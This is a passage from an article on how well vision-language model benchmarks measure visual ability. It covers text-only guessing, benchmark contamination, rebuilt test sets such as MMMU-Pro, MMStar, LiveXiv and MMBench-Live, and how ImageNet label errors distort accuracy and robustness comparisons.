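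|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, 25% | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, 25% | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, 20% | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, 20% | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, 20% | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 47% | 25% |

Even after the correction, the text accounts for a quarter to more than half of what these models achieved, far more than in HumanVQA. Some of this contribution is legitimate, because a medical question may describe the patient's age, symptoms and history, from which a doctor could also make a good guess. Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy from images in every case they tested, but the table has two exceptions. For Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, the images added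 slightly more accuracy than the text alone had achieved.

In one experiment, a text-only model with three billion parameters was trained on about 573,000 questions from ReXVQA, a test on chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same source, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The questions therefore follow patterns that a model can learn, but the result doesn't show that GPT-5 or Gemini had learned them, since neither received that training.

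A model's score when the image is withheld also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it did worse on all three tests they tried than when they left the image out without comment. They infer that the model works differently when it behaves as if an image were present. A simpler possibility is that the instruction made it more cautious.

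One proposed way to clean a test is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left only about a quarter of each test. But three models guessing independently among four options would get at least one correct answer 58 per cent of the time, so random guessing alone would remove more than half of MMMU-Pro. The method also keeps the questions on which the text misleads the models. On what remained of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4 per cent with the images, which is below chance, so the score can't be read as its visual ability with the language prior removed.

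### Why training leaves room for guessing

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) attributes the invented images to the standard training loss, which rewards only a probable answer. The best model that uses the image has an average loss of H(Y | X, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer Y when both the question X and the image V are known. The best model that ignores the image has a loss of H(Y | X). Looking at the image therefore saves

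H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, V) = I(Y; V | X)

which is the information the image gives about the answer beyond what the question already gives. If most questions in the training data have predictable answers, the saving is small and the model has little incentive to look.

The accuracy gain from images varied by subject, from 1.2 to 77.3 points across ten domains. A model that ignored images would lose almost nothing in one domain and fail badly in another, so it seems more likely that models learn to rely on the image to different degrees for different kinds of question.

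The training data also include no examples with missing images, so a model never learns what to do without one. According to the same account, it answers as if it had been given the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. People tend to photograph and ask about things worth noticing, which could explain why the imagined scans show disease so often.

### What models learn about images from text

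The knowledge behind these errors is also useful. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han et al., 2025) found that a language model acquires a good deal of knowledge relevant to visual tasks from training on text alone, and then needs comparatively little multimodal training to use it.

The ability to reason about what a picture shows came mainly from text such as code, mathematics and academic writing, and it kept improving as the share of such text grew. Perception depended more on the vision encoder and the visual instruction tuning data. Text that describes the visual world helped, but the benefit of adding more soon levelled off.

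This division fits the errors on altered images. A model can learn from text that dogs have four legs and how to count, but it must rely on perception to determine whether a particular dog has a fifth leg. The division also means that weakening all of a model's priors would be a poor remedy. Without the prior that dogs have four legs, a model would do better on five-legged dogs but worse on the far more common dogs with a leg hidden behind a chair.

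### Correct without the image, but perhaps still looking

A model that can guess an answer from the question may still use the image when it has one. GPT-4.1 answered 87.0 per cent of the HumanVQA questions correctly with the image and 59.6 per cent without it, so it must have been right both times on at least 46.6 per cent of them. When it had the image, it may have used the image, the text or both to answer those questions, so the number it got right both times is only an upper limit on how many correct answers came from the text alone. The true number could be much lower.

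*Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the same point about individual replies. Nobody can tell from a model's output whether it ignored an image it was given, so the experimenters compared its answers with and without the image as a proxy. Asadi and colleagues likewise say they are not claiming that models never use images.

A model that fails without the image must get something from it, but that may be a spurious cue or just the animal's identity. Pairs of similar images with different answers to the same question, as in VQA v2, are a stronger test. If a model answers "four" when asked how many legs a normal dog has and "five" for an altered one, it has used the image, even if it could have guessed "four" from the question alone.

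## Do gains on standard benchmarks hold on new images and corrected labels?

Most of the scores so far come from fixed test sets that anyone can download. A higher score on such a set is useful only if it carries over to images and questions that nobody has used for training or tuning. A model may do worse on a new set for at least four reasons. The old test's images, questions or answers may have been in the model's training data (contamination). The developers may have tuned the model to the old test's format, such as four lettered options. The new questions may be harder. Or the new images may differ in kind from the old ones, the only one of these reasons that counts as an image shift.

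| Possible reason | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Contamination | Copies of one model trained with and without the test items |
| Tuning to a format | The same images and questions with another answer format |
| Harder items | Two sets matched for difficulty, or people's accuracy on both |
| A shift in the images | The same questions, options and scoring with only the images changed |

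Saxena and colleagues altered the pictures and held the prompts and answer formats fixed. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison by selecting images instead of altering them. They used datasets labelled for several attributes, such as shape, colour and size, and chose training and test images so that the task stayed the same while the mix of attributes changed. Zero-shot models such as CLIP and LLaVA did well on the simple datasets even under shift, and much worse on complex real-world ones. But these models had not been trained on the study's training images, so their low scores on the complex datasets probably reflect a hard task more than a harmful shift.

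### What leaked questions do to a score

Song, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*, deliberately contaminated LLaVA-1.5-7B with test questions from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test. They retrained the model with 1,340 of these questions added early, midway or late in visual instruction tuning. They then tested each version on those questions twice, once with the options in their published order and once with them reordered so that the right answer moved.

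| Leaked test questions | Published order | New order | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 61.5 | +0.1 |
| Early | 71.5 | 68.1 | −3.4 |
| Middle | 69.4 | 67.3 | −2.1 |
| Late | 70.2 | 66.9 | −3.3 |

The leak raised accuracy by 9 points on average, and reordering the options removed only about 3 of those points. A model can therefore keep most of its gain from leaked questions and show only a modest drop on this check.

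Rewording the test items reduced the benefit of leaked data more on captions. Song and colleagues leaked 1,000 items from the captioning test NoCaps into the models' training data, then asked the models to fill in missing words. The leak raised accuracy by 5.2 points on the original captions, but by only 1.1 points on captions machine-translated into Chinese and back.

Song and colleagues ran the same checks on 12 models from 2024 and earlier, and concluded that contamination was significant, particularly in proprietary models. Their evidence for this is weaker than that from the deliberate leak. Reordering the answer options lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and 2.4 on its test questions, while GPT-4o gained slightly on both. But reordering also raised some scores, by as much as 5.2 points for Yi-VL-6B on the newer test MMStar, which is more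 than the 2.9-point fall they class as severe. Leaked questions can't explain a rise, so other causes, such as a preference for certain option letters, must be able to move scores by several points.

They also measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly before the change and wrongly after it. This share is high for any model that guesses, because pure guessing among four options produces this pattern on 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19 per cent, of questions. Fuyu-8b, which was barely above chance on MMStar, had a share of 17.7 per cent.

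Another method compares a multimodal model with the language model inside it. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMStar, defines

multimodal leakage = max(0, multimodal model's accuracy without images − original language model's accuracy)

On MMMU, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6 per cent without images and its language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7, a leakage of 17.9 points. But Mixtral scored 35.1 when the prompt contained two worked examples, which removes more than half of the supposed leakage. On the SEED benchmark, Monkey-Chat scored 36.1 per cent without images, while its language model scored 7.6, or 32.6 with two examples. Much of each gap apparently arose because multimodal training had taught the models to answer in the required format, rather than because they remembered the questions.

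The audit *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (June 2026) found a different false alarm. It tested whether models treated the published order of a test's items as special, which could happen if they had trained on the file. Two of 12 combinations of model and medical test gave a significant result. One was LLaVA-OneVision-7B on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images. However, the older model BLIP-2 gave the same signal, and for both models it disappeared under an arbitrary order. The audit attributes the signal to PathVQA's grouping of questions by slide.

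### Fewer lucky guesses and harder options

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built MMMU-Pro by revising MMMU, the test of college-level questions, in three steps, and they measured the effect of each step. First, they had four language models answer every question ten times without its image, and removed the questions that at least three of the models usually got right. Human experts then raised the number of options per question from about four to ten, with help from GPT-4o and Claude. Finally, annotators put each question and its options inside a screenshot or photograph, so that the model being tested received no separate text.

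| Model | MMMU | After filtering | Ten options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8 | 60.6 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64.5 | 59.3 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 |
| Random guessing | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |

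Adding options lowered the strongest models' scores more than any other single change, partly because guessing succeeds less often with more options. If GPT-4o knew the answers to 53 per cent of the filtered questions and guessed the rest, it would score 64.7 per cent with four options and 59 with ten. It scored 54.0 with ten. So less successful guessing accounts for a little over half of the 10.7-point fall, and the rest comes from GPT-4o choosing new options over answers it had previously chosen.

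Changing the prompt affected scores about as much as changing the number of options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7 per cent on the ten-option questions when prompted to answer directly and 55.0 per cent when prompted to reason step by step.

With ten options, most models moved no more than two places in the ranking. Claude overtook GPT-4o, which had led by less than a point. Putting the question inside the image changed the ranking more. VILA-1.5-40B fell nine places, and its accuracy dropped almost to chance. This format changes the images but also requires models to read the question from them, so the loss is not purely an effect of unfamiliar images.

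These results don't show that MMMU had leaked into training data. The new versions reuse its questions, so a model that had memorised them would keep some of its advantage. There is also no measured human score to show how much harder the new versions are. Yue and colleagues estimated that score from the original human answers, assuming that experts would do equally well when the question was inside the image.

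MMStar also reuses old questions. Its makers took 22,401 questions from six tests, kept the 11,607 that no more than two of eight language models could answer without the image, and selected 1,500 of those by hand. Accuracy fell sharply on the new set. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, averaged 52.2 per cent on the six original tests but scored 30.3 per cent on MMStar. The selection partly determined these scores, because the reviewers sorted the candidates by how many of 16 multimodal models solved them and then tested the same 16 models on the final set.

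The order of the models was again fairly stable, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 for the ten models with published averages on both. However, first place depended on the image resolution used for GPT-4V, which scored 46.1 per cent at low resolution and 57.1 at high resolution, compared with 55.4 for InternLM-XComposer2.

### New images for the same tasks

Some tests regularly replace their questions so that each version is newer than the models' training data. *LiveXiv* (Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) does this with recent scientific papers. GPT-4o wrote questions about the papers' figures and tables. About 30 per cent were removed because a language model could answer them from the text without the images, and Claude Sonnet checked the answers to the rest. The first version has 16,328 questions from 250 papers.

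Shabtay and colleagues compared the ranks of 17 models on LiveXiv with their ranks on three older tests of charts, documents and diagrams. The two rankings agree well overall, with a rank correlation just under 0.9. However, two InternLM-XComposer models fell by more than four places and Phi-3-Vision rose by three, which the researchers present as a sign of possible contamination in the older tests. But the older scores come from other publications and other tasks, so a model that is good at scanned documents and poor at scientific plots would drop even without contamination. Claude came first in both rankings. Its role in checking the questions may have helped it, although swapping the roles of GPT-4o and Claude left the ranking unchanged.

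A second version of LiveXiv offers a better check on contamination. Shabtay and colleagues applied the same method to papers from 2010, which are far more likely to be in the models' training data. The 17 models averaged about 47 per cent on questions about figures from both the old and the new papers. Exposure to a paper therefore gave no visible advantage, though harder figures in the 2010 papers could have hidden one. This does not rule out gains from leaked questions, because the questions were new in both versions.

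*MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026), an attempt to rebuild MMBench with new images, is the closest thing to a repeat of ImageNetV2 for large multimodal models. Its system describes each original task and the kinds of image that recur in it, then searches for matching images. General web searches are limited to recent uploads. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash write the questions. Separate vision tools then extract facts from the image, and a language model without access to the image has to reach the same answer from those facts. The new benchmark has about 5,900 questions, with the same number of options as in MMBench. People who checked samples found 96 per cent of the answers correct.

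Liu and colleagues tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Scores ranged from 73.9 per cent for InstructBLIP to 83.1 for Qwen2.5-VL, and the rank correlation with the original MMBench was 0.83, which for six models is consistent with a few adjacent models trading places. For individual abilities, such as comparing two objects, the correlation was only 0.43, so a model's relative strengths were preserved much less well than its overall rank.

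The ranking of the top models also depended on how the test was made. Qwen3-VL-8B came third in the main version, but first when the researchers used Qwen models instead of GPT-5 mini to describe the tasks and collect the images. This could be chance, or it could be a bias towards models from the same family as those used to build the test.

The size of any drop is unknown because Liu and colleagues published correlations with the old scores but not the scores themselves. Old scores from other papers give contradictory results. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2 per cent on the MMBench questions that Saxena and colleagues used, about 10 points higher than on the new test. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 65.0 per cent in the MMStar paper, about 10 points lower than on the new test, because that paper used a stricter rule under which guessing scores zero.

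MMBench-Live can also be used to test methods for detecting contamination. Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL's confidence in its answers to questions in their original wording and to paraphrases. On a scale from 0 to 1, confidence was higher with the original wording by an average of 0.012 on MMBench and 0.006 on MMBench-Live, and both differences were statistically significant. But Qwen2.5-VL is older than the models used to write the MMBench-Live questions, so its training data can't have included them. About half of the difference on MMBench may therefore have nothing to do with contamination.

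We found no study that tests the leading proprietary models of late 2026 on new images collected to match an existing benchmark. The evidence that model rankings carry over to such images comes from small open models and the proprietary models of 2024.

### Relabelling ImageNet

To check old results, Kisel and colleagues kept ImageNet's validation images but replaced the labels. Earlier studies had estimated that about a fifth of the validation labels contain errors, and that 15 to 21 per cent of the images show objects from several classes although each has only one label. Trained annotators labelled every ImageNet object they could see in 31,250 images from 625 classes. The new labels are not yet public, so no model can have trained on them.

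The annotators found one class in 58 per cent of the images, several in 38 per cent and none in 4 per cent. In nearly 10 per cent of the images, they found ImageNet objects but rejected the original label. Kisel and colleagues accept any of an image's new labels as correct. If an image has no valid label, they accept every answer.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
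| EVA-02 | 90.1 | 90.0 | −0.1 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2 | 88.9 | +0.7 |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 84.1 | 87.1 | +3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 76.4 | 82.4 | +6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 68.7 | 76.7 | +7.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 64.3 | 72.6 | +8.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 62.0 | 70.6 | +8.6 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1 | 47.9 | +10.8 |

The gap between GPT-4o and EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, fell from 13.7 points to 7.7. Leaving out images without a valid label changes the new gap only slightly, to 8.0 points, with GPT-4o at 81.6 per cent and EVA-02 at 89.6.

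EVA-02 scored almost the same on the original and new labels because its losses and gains cancelled out. Its answers matched both sets of labels on 84.4 per cent of the images, only the original labels on 5.8 per cent, and only the new ones on 5.7 per cent. For GPT-4o, the last two shares were 3.6 and 9.6 per cent. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the habits of ImageNet's labellers from the training set, including their mistakes, and repeating those mistakes counted as correct under the original validation labels.

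Pictures with several objects cause a similar problem. One photograph was originally labelled "sunglasses", but the annotators also marked a T-shirt and a bubble. A model that answers "T-shirt" is wrong by the original label. A classifier trained on ImageNet has had many more chances than a zero-shot model to learn which object the labellers tend to choose.

GPT-4o still trailed EVA-02 overall after the labels were corrected. On pictures with a single label that was the same in the original and corrected sets, EVA-02 scored 96.4 per cent and GPT-4o 86.1. GPT-4o led on pictures where the two sets disagreed, scoring 38.3 per cent to EVA-02's 26.8 among those with a single new label. On 159 images of weasels and their relatives, an expert's relabelling raised GPT-4o's score from 64.2 to 84.3 per cent and EVA-02's from 73.6 to 80.5, which put GPT-4o ahead.

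The new labels also contain errors, particularly on the disputed images. Annotators reviewed those images a second time, with suggestions from GPT-4o, SigLIP 2 and both sets of labels, but without seeing which source each suggestion came from. In about half the cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. In the first round, the annotators had seen 20 model predictions per image, which may also have biased them towards answers that models tend to give.

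### The same images in different formats

Kisel and colleagues found that how models were asked and scored could matter more than which labels were used. The table shows how often models gave an answer outside the list in the closed-list format. It also shows their accuracy on the new labels when such answers count as wrong and when they are replaced by the nearest listed name. The last column gives accuracy in the open format, which has no list.

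| Model | Answers outside the list | Counted as wrong | Nearest listed name | No list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.9 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 10.5 | 71.4 | 74.4 | 76.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 26.8 | 52.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 |

LLaVA-OneVision trails InternVL3.5 by almost 20 points under the strict rule but leads it by more than 2 points with no list. Testing only one format could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about which model recognises objects better.

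Multiple choice makes classification far easier. On a sample of 625 images with the original labels, GPT-4o scored 99.6 per cent when the three wrong options were random classes, 90.7 per cent when they were classes that EVA-02 often confuses with the right one, and 74.7 per cent when it had the full list of classes. A test with random wrong options could therefore show almost no difference between two good models, or between two sets of images.

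Scores also depended on how the images were grouped into requests. Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten images per request. Its accuracy on the original labels was 75.8 per cent when the ten were a random mixture and 86.0 per cent when they all had the same original label, because the model tended to give every image in a request the same answer. Grouping images by label also raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 13.5 points. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6 per cent with one image per request to 27.2 per cent with ten.

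### How label errors distort a robustness gap

The relabelling study uses only images from ImageNet's validation set, which is the reference test, so it corrects comparisons between models on those images but does not measure robustness to shift. However, wrong labels in either the reference test or the shifted test will distort the robustness gap between them.

Suppose a share e of a test's labels is wrong, and a model's true accuracy is a on every part of the test. Let m be the share of wrongly labelled images on which the model happens to give the same wrong answer as the label. Then

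measured accuracy = (1 − e) × a + e × m

A model with a true accuracy of 90 per cent on the reference test and 80 per cent on the shifted test has a true gap of 10 points.

| Label errors | Reference | Shifted | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 10% in the reference test, model never matches them | 81 | 80 | 1 |
| 10% in the shifted test, model never matches them | 90 | 72 | 18 |
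| 10% in both tests, model never matches them | 81 | 72 | 9 |
| 10% in the reference test, model matches half of them | 86 | 80 | 6 |

Label errors in the reference test narrow the apparent gap, and label errors in the shifted test widen it. The second and last rows show how two equally good models can appear to differ in robustness. A classifier trained on ImageNet may reproduce half of the wrong labels and have an apparent gap of 6 points, while a zero-shot model that reproduces none of them has an apparent gap of 1 point.

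The same effect can inflate effective robustness, which relies on reference accuracy to predict shifted accuracy. On the original labels, the largest SigLIP 2 model scored 84.1 per cent and a version of DINOv3 that classifies images by their nearest neighbours in ImageNet's training set scored 84.2. On the new labels, they scored 87.1 and 85.6. Anyone who matched the two models on the original labels would therefore mistake some of SigLIP 2's higher reference accuracy for robustness. The error is about 1.5 points of reference accuracy, which is enough to change which of two similar models looks more robust but far too small to explain CLIP's 35-point lead on sketches.
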